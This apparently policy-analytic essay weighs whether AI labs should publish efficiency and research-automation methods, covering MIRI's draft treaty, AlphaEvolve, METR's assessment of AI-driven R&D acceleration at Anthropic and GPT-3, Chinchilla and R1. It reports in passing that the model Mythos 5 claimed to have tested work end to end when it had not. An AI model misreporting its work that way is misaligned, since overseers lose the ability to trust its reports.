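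Hooker calls this the "hardware lottery", in which an idea wins because it suits the available tools and not because it is better than the alternatives. Most of the ideas behind deep neural networks took decades to succeed, in part because the processors of the time were bad at matrix multiplication. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later another group solved the same problem with two processor cores and four GPUs.

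Other methods lose the lottery because they suit standard hardware poorly. Capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Pruning, which deletes individual weights that a model hardly uses, compresses models very well, but when Hooker wrote, standard hardware couldn't skip the scattered gaps it leaves.

A new chip can turn a published method that nobody used into one that speeds up training. Software also influences chip design. Hooker notes that new hardware pays off only if it is used for more than three years, so designers build for methods they expect to stay popular. If a lab publishes a method and it is widely adopted, chip designers have a reason to build for it, and the software gain becomes a hardware gain a few years later. A lab that withheld only its software results, or only its hardware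 results, would be separating two kinds of research that affect each other.

### Five tests

These cases suggest five questions for a lab deciding whether to publish a method. The answers can differ widely from one efficiency method to another.

The most obvious question is how large the gain is, and a useful unit is months of ordinary progress. Ho and colleagues estimated that software efficiency grows about 2.83x a year. At that rate, a method that multiplies efficiency by g is worth

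months = 12 × ln(g) / ln(2.83)

A 1.2x gain is worth about two months and a 2x gain about eight, with the gain measured over the whole job. If attention takes up a third of a training run and a new method makes it nine times as fast, the run takes 2/3 + 1/27 of its old time, or about 70%. The overall gain is then only 1.4x, worth about four months.

The next question is how widely a method applies. Muon works on nearly any large language model, while sparse attention mainly helps models that read long texts. Some methods, perhaps including mixture of experts, help mainly when the training budget is large.

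A lab should also ask how much a reader could do with the paper alone. Anyone who trains models can try the Muon optimizer in an afternoon. Getting training to work in 8-bit numbers takes skilled engineers weeks or months of trial and error. A chip design is close to useless without a manufacturer.

Rediscovery lag is the time other developers would need to find the method by themselves. Publishing can bring a given capability forward by at most this lag or the number of months of progress the gain is equal to, whichever is smaller. If others would find a 2x method in three months anyway, publishing it speeds them up by at most three months, because after that they would have the method either way. A 1.2x method that nobody would find for five years speeds them up by only two months, because the gain itself is that small. This assumes steady progress and leaves out any extra research that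 the early gain makes possible.

The lag is hard to know in advance, but past cases give some hints. Moonshot and DeepSeek published their own versions of block-based sparse attention in the same week. Researchers at DeepMind, then separate from Google's main research group, published speculative decoding about two months after Leviathan and colleagues. By contrast, Adam had been in use for about a decade before Muon was widely adopted, although a related optimizer called Shampoo appeared in 2018.

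In July 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team cataloged the compute developers had used to find algorithmic innovations in leading open models. A team limited to eight Nvidia H100 chips could still have found about half of the innovations. When so little equipment is enough, many groups can look for the same idea at once.

The remaining question is whether the method helps train models or only helps run a product. This distinction still separates Muon, a training optimizer, from a faster chat window, but it has become less clear as reinforcement learning has come to depend on inference.

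### Small devices and shared libraries

Efficiency research that helps models run on phones looks harmless on most of these tests. A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, more memory than most phones have available. Rounding each weight to 4 bits reduces that to 3.5 gigabytes. The phone's owner can then run a model that already existed, and nobody trains a stronger one as a result.

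Some of this work eventually reaches the frontier. The first TPU used 8-bit numbers only to run trained models, and within a decade DeepSeek was using them to train a leading model. Methods that let people train, not just run, capable models on ordinary equipment deserve more caution, because that equipment is far more plentiful than AI chips and far harder to track.

General-purpose libraries are harder to classify. PyTorch, the open-source toolkit most AI researchers use to build their models, has probably done more to speed up AI than any single paper. Hooker describes how researchers in the 1980s and 1990s struggled to build neural networks in languages suited to other kinds of AI, and how tools such as Torch, PyTorch's forerunner, later made the work much easier. But biologists, weather forecasters and students also use PyTorch, and the large labs would manage without it.

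The tests make more sense applied to each addition to a software library such as PyTorch than to the library as a whole. A fix for an error message fails all of them. In 2023 PyTorch's developers built in FlashAttention, which let anyone use it with one line of code. A lab that leaves a training trick out of its papers but includes it in an open-source release has still published it.

### OpenAI's Fourier transform algorithms

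The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Since 1965 the standard method, the fast Fourier transform, has needed on the order of n log n operations for n samples. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that needs slightly fewer, though *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) calls it faster only "in some VERY theoretical sense". On November 24 the company proved that the minimum in the standard theoretical model is n√(log n), up to arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) notes that an outsider has rebuilt and rechecked the computer-verified proof.

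For a signal of about a million samples, n is 2^20 and log n is 20. Ignoring constant factors, the old method needs about 20 operations per sample and the new one about √20, or 4.5, so the new one would be about 4.5 times as fast. But if the new method's constant is c times the old one's, it is faster only when √(log n) is greater than c, or log n is greater than c². If its constant is five times as large, the new method is faster only for signals of more than 2^25 samples, about 34 million. If its constant is ten times as large, the signal would need more than 2^100 samples, far more than all the world's computers can store.

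The theoretical model also ignores most of what determines speed on a real chip. It counts each weighted sum of two values as one operation, whatever the precision of the weights, and leaves out the time spent moving data. Some language models have replaced attention with the fast Fourier transform, which needs far fewer operations on long texts, but they ran slower than well-tuned Transformers because the transform made poor use of GPUs. In *FlashFFTConv*, Fu, Kumbong and colleagues (2023) rearranged the calculation to suit the parts of the GPU that multiply matrices, and sped it up by as much as 7.93 times. That is more than the 4.5-fold speedup the new theorem would give at a million samples, even if the constants were equal.

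Mainstream Transformers hardly use the Fourier transform, so even an infinitely fast one would save them almost nothing. They multiply matrices constantly, however, and in October OpenAI showed how to multiply two n × n matrices in about n^2.25 operations, against n^3 for the textbook method. For matrices 4,096 wide, the ratio between the two formulas is 512. Yet according to a comment quoted in thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, nobody has found a case where the method is faster in practice. In November OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that no method limited to adding, subtracting and multiplying can bring the exponent below 2.25, and it claims the same for methods that also divide. The Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) points out that this paper contains no new algorithm and will not speed up graphics chips.

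Publication probably did little harm here for another reason too. A single OpenAI model produced the October results, with about three hours of computing per solution, and other companies' models are likely to become as capable soon. The mathematician David Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, studied a companion result on multiplying very long integers and wrote that "results like these were bound to start appearing soon anyway". Somebody may still turn the matrix result into practical code, and a paper describing how would deserve much stricter review.

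The table applies the five tests to every example. The lags are guesses based on how soon others published similar ideas or how long a chip takes to develop. The ratings are rough judgments about publication alone.

| Method | Reported gain | Models it suits | Usable from a paper | Rediscovery lag | Helps training or running | Effect of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI chip (TPU) | 2x per watt in the 2025 generation | Nearly all | Barely | Years | Both | Weak |
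| FlashAttention | 15% to 3x | All Transformers | Yes | Months | Both | Moderate |
| 8-bit training | Up to 2x | Most large models | Partly | Months | Both | Moderate |
| Mixture of experts | 2.5x | Mainly large models | Partly | Months | Both | Moderate to strong |
| Sparse attention | 6x to 9x on long texts | Models that read long texts | Mostly | Weeks | Both | Moderate |
| Muon | 2x | Nearly all | Yes | Perhaps years | Training | Strong |
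| DAPO | About half the steps | Reasoning models | Yes | Months | Training | Moderate |
| Multi-site training | 400x less traffic, no less computation | Most | Partly | Months to years | Training | Weak, unless limits on compute exist |
| Speculative decoding | 2x to 3x faster output | All language models | Yes | About two months | Running, and reinforcement learning | Weak to moderate |
| Compression for phones | 4x less memory | Most | Yes | Months | Running | Weak |
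| General-purpose library | Depends on the addition | Nearly all | Yes, as code | Short | Both | Depends on the addition |
| Fourier transform algorithms | At most 4.5x at a million samples, before constants | Very few | Theory only | Short | Neither so far | Weak |

### A draft treaty's definition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligent AI, has written one of the most detailed definitions of this category. It appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that MIRI framed around the United States and China. Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

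- better training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce the computational resources" it needs
- methods for training at scattered, unmonitored sites, or for getting around the treaty's limits on computation
- advances in manufacturing AI chips and their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

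Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. An international body would sort restricted research into a controlled class, which it would monitor, and a prohibited class. Countries could not fund, teach, host or publish prohibited research.

The treaty covers algorithms because it also caps the size of training runs, and better algorithms allow a run under the cap to produce a more capable model. The draft prohibits runs above 10^24 operations, and MIRI assumes that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After three years at that rate, a run at the cap would do what 2.7 × 10^25 operations do today, which is above the 10^25 that GPT-4 probably exceeded. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has since suggested that the cost of matching an older model may fall as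 much as 60x a year, in which case the same 27-fold gain would take about ten months.

MIRI worries even more about sudden jumps in efficiency, which would give inspectors no warning. Its example is the Transformer, which by itself cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress. The draft would also allow restrictions on approaches to AI other than machine learning, because they might need far less computing power.

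MIRI's list and the five tests are consistent on generality, and both would cover a method like Muon if a 2x gain counts as dramatic. The draft doesn't specify whether it does. Its article includes words such as "significantly" and "dramatically", but according to its explanatory notes, the ban would have to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". Research that yields a 1.2x improvement could therefore be legal under the article's wording but illegal under the notes.

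The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, sets no minimum size for the improvements it restricts. Its *Article VIII* restricts improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that raise capabilities or the efficiency of "AI development, deployment, or use". *Article II* lists those methods, including architectures, optimizers, tokenizers, data curation and reinforcement learning algorithms, but leaves out methods that don't change a trained model's weights, such as prompting. Read literally, the treaty would restrict rounding a frontier model's weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware, because rounding changes them. It might not restrict speculative decoding, although that speeds up the same model by two to three times. Another proposal, *an international treaty to implement a global compute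 cap*, defines an algorithmic improvement by its results, such as a reduction in computing resources, data or time, which would cover both techniques.

The tests and MIRI's restrictions differ most on chips and multi-site training. Under the tests, publishing research on either is weakly acceleratory, because few readers can build a chip from a paper and because multi-site training saves no computation. MIRI restricts both, mainly because they would make cheating easier. A data center with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide, and small clusters in many places are harder to find than one large site. The draft also considers restricting research into consumer hardware that can train AI efficiently, if it threatened inspections.

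Rediscovery lag is not a factor in the treaty because the ban would also apply to the rediscoverers. It matters a great deal when a single lab withholds a paper while everyone else continues their research. Even so, MIRI suggests that governments could begin restricting research at home by focusing on publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

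## Tools that automate AI research

Research automation is the use of tools that do part of researchers' work, such as programs that write and test code. These tools save researchers' time and help with every project a lab starts afterward, so other gains arrive faster. An optimizer such as Muon gives a one-time reduction in the cost of training, whereas a coding tool also helps researchers find the next optimizer.

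A method that halves computation gives a one-time gain equal to about eight months of ordinary software progress. A tool that makes all software research 10% faster adds only 1.2 months of progress in a year, so it would need almost seven years to match the method. A tool that doubles the pace matches the method after eight months, and its advantage grows after that.

The size of a method's gain limits how much time other developers can save by learning of it. A tool has no such limit, because it saves them more time the longer they would otherwise have gone without it. If they would need five years to build a tool that speeds up research by 10%, publishing it puts them six months ahead by the end of that time.

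### The loop and what could slow it

AI models that speed up AI research help produce better models, which can speed it up further. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 blog post about a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, starts from an early coding assistant that does perhaps 1% of the work of building a new AI. Later systems might do 2%, 5% or 50%, and an AI that could do anything people do would by definition do all of it. Davidson predicted it would take about three years to get from AI that could do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do every job.

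The tasks AI can't do limit how much it can speed up research. If AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the whole job runs 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating 1% of the work makes almost no difference, automating 50% doubles the speed, and automating 90% makes the work ten times as fast. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, which are probably the hardest.

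Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, since it counts quantity, not quality. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the figure implies, in a post he marked as his own opinion and not METR's. One reader restated a strict limit on such gains, under which even instant coding could only double output if half of a researcher's time went on other work and every piece of code needed its share of that work. An eightfold rise means that the limit is looser than this, or that much of the extra code is worth little.

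The supply of chips for experiments is another limit. An AI agent can propose a hundred changes to a training method in an hour, but testing them takes chips, and so does running the agent. Training methods that need less computing power loosen this limit, because the same chips can then run more experiments.

New ideas may also get harder to find. Suppose AI did all the research, and each doubling of software efficiency let a lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Suppose also that the first doubling took 12 months. If each doubling needed 1.5 times as much effort as the one before, the next two would take 9 months and about 7 months. If each needed three times as much, they would take 18 and 27 months, so progress would slow down even though each doubling still added AI researchers.

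### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is one of the best-documented of these tools and improves computer programs by trial and selection. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the process. A person first supplies instructions, a working program to start from, and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs. AlphaEvolve then selects programs from its database and puts them into a prompt, and language models suggest changes. It compiles the new programs, runs them through the evaluator, adds only the best correct ones to the database, and repeats the process.

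AlphaEvolve also keeps some variety in the database, for example programs of different length or complexity, because a search that kept only the top scorers could get stuck on small variations of one idea. The language models never change during the search, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes, so all the computation goes to inference and running the candidates. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) explains that the system used a fast, cheap model, Gemini Flash, to explore many ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro for deeper suggestions.

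Google DeepMind reported gains at several levels of its own operations:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.
- A better way to split up a large matrix multiplication made one kernel, a small program that does a single calculation on a chip, 23% faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
- Changes to the low-level GPU code for FlashAttention made it up to 32.5% faster.
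- A rewritten arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication, with unnecessary bits removed, went into the design of a coming TPU.

None of these is large. If a 23% faster kernel cut training time by only 1%, the kernel must have taken up about a twentieth of that time. A 1% saving is equivalent to about three and a half days of ordinary software progress. The saving in labor matters more. Google DeepMind wrote that optimizing a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

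Google has since extended AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May of this year, reports that the company regularly uses the system to design the next generation of TPUs. The system also found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, in two days instead of months. Google now also uses its general-purpose models for the same kind of work. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that Gemini models were already helping to build the next Gemini, according to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026).

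AlphaEvolve works only where a program can score the result. A program can quickly check whether a circuit still multiplies correctly or a kernel runs faster. But finding out whether a new architecture will produce a better frontier model may take a long and expensive training run, and AlphaEvolve can't do thousands of those.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the whole loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. METR staff worked with Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29. According to METR's summary, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic held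 back a few items that it considered too sensitive.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where anyone can check whether the model succeeded.

Much of the public evidence for it comes from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. From October 2025, the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae reported that METR listed several reasons the figure might be off. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was a quarter faster than in that period, 1.9x would shrink to about 1.5x. The estimate could also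 be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

Outsiders could not have arrived at the 1.9x estimate by themselves. Anthropic's published estimate, in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7x. METR's was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of those models, which finished training between July and October.

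METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess was that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace of progress had doubled, for example, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. METR was very uncertain about the 80% figure, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helped people with their work and made few fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

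The most dramatic numbers came from informal polls on the company's Slack, where employees with access to the strongest internal model guessed on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR called this very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because a speedup for individuals isn't the same as a speedup for the whole company. The guess could still be consistent with a twofold speedup overall, if AI made people 12 times as fast at a little over half of their old work and no faster at the rest.

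METR had earlier reason to be cautious about self-reports. In its 2025 trial, summarized in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI tools randomly allowed on some and forbidden on others. They thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Those tools were much weaker, so the slowdown is little evidence about 2026, but programmers may well still misjudge how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) also criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and its framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April, casts doubt on a claim of fourfold productivity on similar grounds. Taken literally, the claim would mean that AI helped as much as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

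METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next twelve months. It said its view of these limits had changed several times during the investigation and that it was not confident in its current view.

Anthropic had sounded calmer before. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration that the company could attribute to AI. It said Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and gave examples of the model's failures, such as claiming to have tested work from end to end when it hadn't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, from September 1, still described the effect on the company's research as in line with current trends. METR's tests of both models had supported those judgments. After seeing the internal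 data, however, METR said Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### What Anthropic removed

METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether Anthropic had made cuts and whether the findings depended on the removed material. Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

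Anthropic said it made the cuts to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers, according to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch republished in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR listed the important kinds of evidence in a table and marked whether it could discuss each. It also conceded that the public now has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal. Even with access to all the evidence, researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together.

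Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the cuts by arguing that the material was commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. In the statement, which ETV Bharat quotes in full, he also admitted that cutting so much made it harder for outsiders to check METR's work. He thought Anthropic had made the right call but said it was still weighing the question.

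McCandlish's argument is stronger for some of the evidence than for the rest. A breakdown of which research tasks Claude speeds up, and by how much, would help a competitor decide where to use its own agents. Outsiders would also need that breakdown to test the 80% figure, so the tradeoff he describes is real here. The benchmark scores of unreleased models would help a competitor much less, and METR was able to use those publicly. Anthropic could also show the full report to a few people without publishing it. thezvi, for example, urged Congress to subpoena it.

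### Google DeepMind's more modest figures

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion three weeks before METR. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came out in October with its new flagship model. According to the Russian report on it, Google DeepMind had found no significant acceleration of AI research from beginning to end, and rated the risk of such acceleration as low for now.

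AI was writing more than 75% of the company's production code, but staff handed only 11.9% of code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs went wrong. Argon solved only about half of the problems in an internal test.

Google DeepMind also tracked its progress with an index built from 92 benchmarks. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 1, 2026, and by 0.118 a month afterward. The later rate is about 1.3 times the earlier one, which is the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, but the difference was not statistically significant. A test on a few months of data can easily miss a real change of that size, so the result does not rule out a modest acceleration. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute.

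The assessment also relied on a survey of only 12 senior staff, which is weak evidence against a speed-up at Google if self-reports are weak evidence of one at Anthropic.

By the end of November, however, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was telling the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He promised to keep people in charge of the process because he worried about losing control (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026). He gave no figure for how much self-improvement had contributed (unwire.hk, *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督*, 2026).

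The loop may have sped up in those six weeks, during which Google kept releasing new models. The incentives also differed, since a company benefits from a low estimate in a safety report and a high one in an interview about catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Kavukcuoglu gave no number, so the October figures remain the better evidence on Google, and they don't rule out a speed-up of about 1.3x.

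### What would help other developers

A lab with a good research tool could publish the tool, its design, how its staff use it, or its findings about why the tool speeds up research. These options would probably affect other developers very differently.

Google published AlphaEvolve's design, and others quickly copied it. By November 2025, six months later, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) listed three similar open-source systems: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. The mathematicians who worked on Zarankiewicz numbers, which concern how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold without a forbidden pattern, built their search on OpenEvolve. Publishing the design probably did little harm. The loop is simple enough that another frontier developer could have worked it out, and DeepMind had shown in 2023 that language models could find new results by writing programs.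 Most of the value lies in the models and the evaluators, and the evaluator for a TPU circuit is useless without the circuit.

Releasing a finished tool saves readers the trouble of building it. *KernelBrain* (2026), a paper about automatic optimization of GPU kernels, refers to several that anyone can download, including KernelLLM and KernelAgent from Meta and CudaLLM from ByteDance. Tools like these would help a small company with few kernel experts more than a frontier developer with many. Google instead sells AlphaEvolve, which had a limited release to Google Cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and became generally available in July 2026. One customer, the payments company Klarna, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models. That gain would count as eight months of progress on the five tests if it carried over to frontier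 models, though Klarna had probably tuned its model far less than a frontier developer would.

Working practices are harder to judge. They include which tasks to give to agents, how to check the results, and how many agents one person can supervise. METR heard that most of the gain at Anthropic came from AI helping people, so these practices may account for much of it. A competitor with a strong model could adopt them in weeks and apply them to every project. But they go out of date with each new model, so a lab that waited a year to publish them would give away very little.

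Publishing the findings about causes would probably speed up AI research the most, at least at other frontier labs. Suppose Anthropic found that agents speed up work on reinforcement learning threefold and work on pretraining hardly at all. A competitor that learned this could immediately reassign its people and chips, without copying any code. A university group could do almost nothing with the same finding. Other frontier developers may already know such things, though. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI said it was making strong progress toward an AI researcher that could advance deep learning by March 2028, so OpenAI must be studying the same questions.

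The case for publishing the overall rate of progress is stronger. Competitors who learn that Anthropic's rate has doubled, mostly because of AI, can infer that automating research works, but most of them already believed it. Policymakers can use the rate to judge how much time they have. Christiano's case for sharing measurements of what models can do also applies here, and Anthropic let METR publish the rate.

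### Refusing to help customers build AI

A lab can keep all of its research secret and still speed up its competitors by selling them its best coding model. Anthropic has tried to limit this. According to its June system card, Fable 5, the version of the model for general use, comes with classifiers (programs that screen requests) for work on "frontier LLM [large language model] development", such as building pretraining pipelines or distributed training infrastructure, or designing AI chips. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up AI development overall and about helping developers who might lack comparable safeguards, but was uncertain how severe the risk was.

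When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's own apps, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at release) answers instead, and the app notifies the user. Software that calls the model directly gets a refusal by default, labeled with the reason. Anthropic started with a different version of the safeguard and switched to this one within two days of the release.

The restriction goes further than the rule against publishing because it withholds labor as well as knowledge. But a developer whose request Fable 5 refuses can usually get an answer from Opus 4.8 or another company's model, so it loses only the difference in quality. Anthropic's own staff use models stronger than any on sale.

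Both of McCandlish's motives appear here as well. In the system card, Anthropic justified the safeguard by citing the danger of acceleration. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for software developers, describes the blocked requests as ones that could help with "the development of competing AI models", which the company's commercial terms restrict. The guide also warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the same refusal. Anthropic charges customers for these refusals to deter people from probing the safeguard, and says it sees few false alarms in this category.

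## Does publishing speed up other developers?

A lab that withholds a method slows other developers only if they can't soon get it some other way. The argument that publishing speeds them up has four premises:

- Other developers don't already have the result.
- A paper gets it to them sooner than their own research, new hires or leaks would.
- They have the chips, data and skill to use it.
- The gain adds to their progress and doesn't just replace an advance they would have made anyway.

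If any of these is false for a paper, publishing it does not speed anyone up. Whether a faster pace does harm is a separate question.

### How much time a paper can save

The numbers in this model are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose the effective compute of every frontier developer grows tenfold a year, which lies between the 8.6x and 11.6x that the published growth rates imply. A method that gets 1.5 times as much out of the same chips is then worth

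log 1.5 / log 10 = 0.176 years

or about 2.1 months of progress. A 2x method is worth 3.6 months and a 3x method 5.7 months. These figures are smaller than the ones in the five tests because they count growth in spending and better chips as well as software.

The five tests capped this benefit at the rediscovery lag or the months the gain is worth, whichever is smaller, but they left out adoption time. A developer needs time to get a published method working, so a paper puts it ahead only by the lag minus that time. The table uses an adoption time of three months and measures the lag up to the point where the developer would have had its own working version without the paper.

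| Rediscovery lag | Time with the method early | Most that any capability comes forward | Lasting gain if early access makes research 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | None | None |
| 4 months | 1 month | 1 month | 0.1 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2.1 months | 0.3 months |
| 12 months | 9 months | 2.1 months | 0.9 months |
| 24 months | 21 months | 2.1 months | 2.1 months |

Outside the last column, the effect is temporary. If the lag is a year, publishing does not change when a capability three years away arrives.

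The speedup from publishing lasts when later work builds on the method. A developer that can run more experiments for nine months finds its next improvement sooner and keeps that head start. As an illustration, a 10% speedup over a two-year lag would add up to a lasting gain of about two months. The speedup also lasts if nobody else would have found the method. If early adopters publish improvements that the original lab lacked, that lab speeds up too.

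### GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in May 2020. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, compared nine models of this kind. DeepMind had a better one, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 was published. The first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after publication.

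DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data. According to Rethink Priorities, they learned from GPT-3 how useful such models would be and how predictably making them larger would improve them. Most other developers mainly lacked compute and experienced staff, which a paper can't provide. GPT-3's final training run used about $12 million of compute, and the whole project used about $49 million, including failed runs and experiments. For a typical project of this kind, compute cost about 16 times as much as labor, with a 90% interval of 3 to 81 times.

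OpenAI's published technical details helped other developers a little. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, probably saved about a month by copying GPT-3's training settings. The lack of open-source training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. Announcing GPT-3 and its results but keeping the settings secret would hardly have slowed DeepMind.

Rethink Priorities also estimated that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws behind it, another developer would have built a comparable model or discovered the scaling laws in about six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. If that developer had built the model, publication saved no time, since DeepMind needed seven months to build one even with the papers. If it had discovered only the scaling laws, it would still have had to build the model, so publication saved about six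 months. The estimate doesn't separate these cases, and it rests on one researcher's judgment after about 500 hours of work and exchanges with about 30 experts.

Publication dates can easily make other developers look slower than they are. DeepMind took seven months to pass GPT-3 with Gopher, but it didn't publish Gopher until December 2021, 19 months after GPT-3.

Researchers also took knowledge with them when they changed companies. Some of Anthropic's founders had helped build GPT-3 at OpenAI, so they did not need the GPT-3 paper. One outside guess is that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 by mid-2021.

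### The Chinchilla recipe

The Chinchilla paper is a better example of research that changed what others did. GPT-3 was trained on about 1.7 tokens of text per weight, and Meta's OPT on about one. In March 2022, DeepMind's paper recommended about 20. Eleven months later, Meta released its next family of models, LLaMA, the largest of which was trained on about 21. Meta reported that a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3 on most tests, although GPT-3 was 13 times as large.

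At least one wealthy competitor lacked the Chinchilla result. Google's PaLM, which came out a week after the Chinchilla paper, had 540 billion weights and was trained on about 1.4 tokens per weight. DeepMind had trained more than 400 models to get the result, and few developers could afford that.

Rethink Priorities estimates a roughly threefold saving for a GPT-3 equivalent, which equals 5.7 months of growth at a rate of tenfold a year. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, suggest that the paper may have increased the number of developers able to build powerful language models, but they don't say by how many. No one knows how soon another lab would have noticed the mistake. OpenAI didn't disclose how it trained GPT-4, so it may already have known.

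The Chinchilla paper's exact ratio of training text to model weights went out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, developers trained the open-weight models of 2025 on about 20 times as much text per active weight as the Chinchilla rule recommends, partly because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run than a large one. They still followed the paper's main lesson, that models needed more text, but no longer used its formula.

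### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through a problem at length before answering. It also showed that scores rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning. It did not publish the training recipe, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

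DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model about ten weeks after the o1 preview. Alibaba followed in the same month and Google in December. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a paper on how it trained the model. By the measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), R1 was 130 days behind the first closed model with an equal score, which is exactly the time between the o1 preview and R1's release.

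Replications of R1 came much faster. Within a week, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, spent about $30 to reproduce the basic effect by training a small model on a number game. A group in Hong Kong did something similar for mathematics with a model of 7 billion weights. Eight weeks after R1, DAPO reported a higher score than DeepSeek had achieved with a model of the same size.

Developers took four months to match o1, whose method OpenAI hid, and days to reproduce R1's published method, but the difference is not a fair measure of how much publishing sped them up. The work done in days was getting a small model to improve at a number game, which is far easier than matching o1. By January, researchers had also had four months to think about how OpenAI might have done it. R1's reinforcement learning method came from a DeepSeek paper of February 2024, so it was public before o1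 existed. And because DeepSeek released R1's weights, others could train their own models on its answers without repeating its training.

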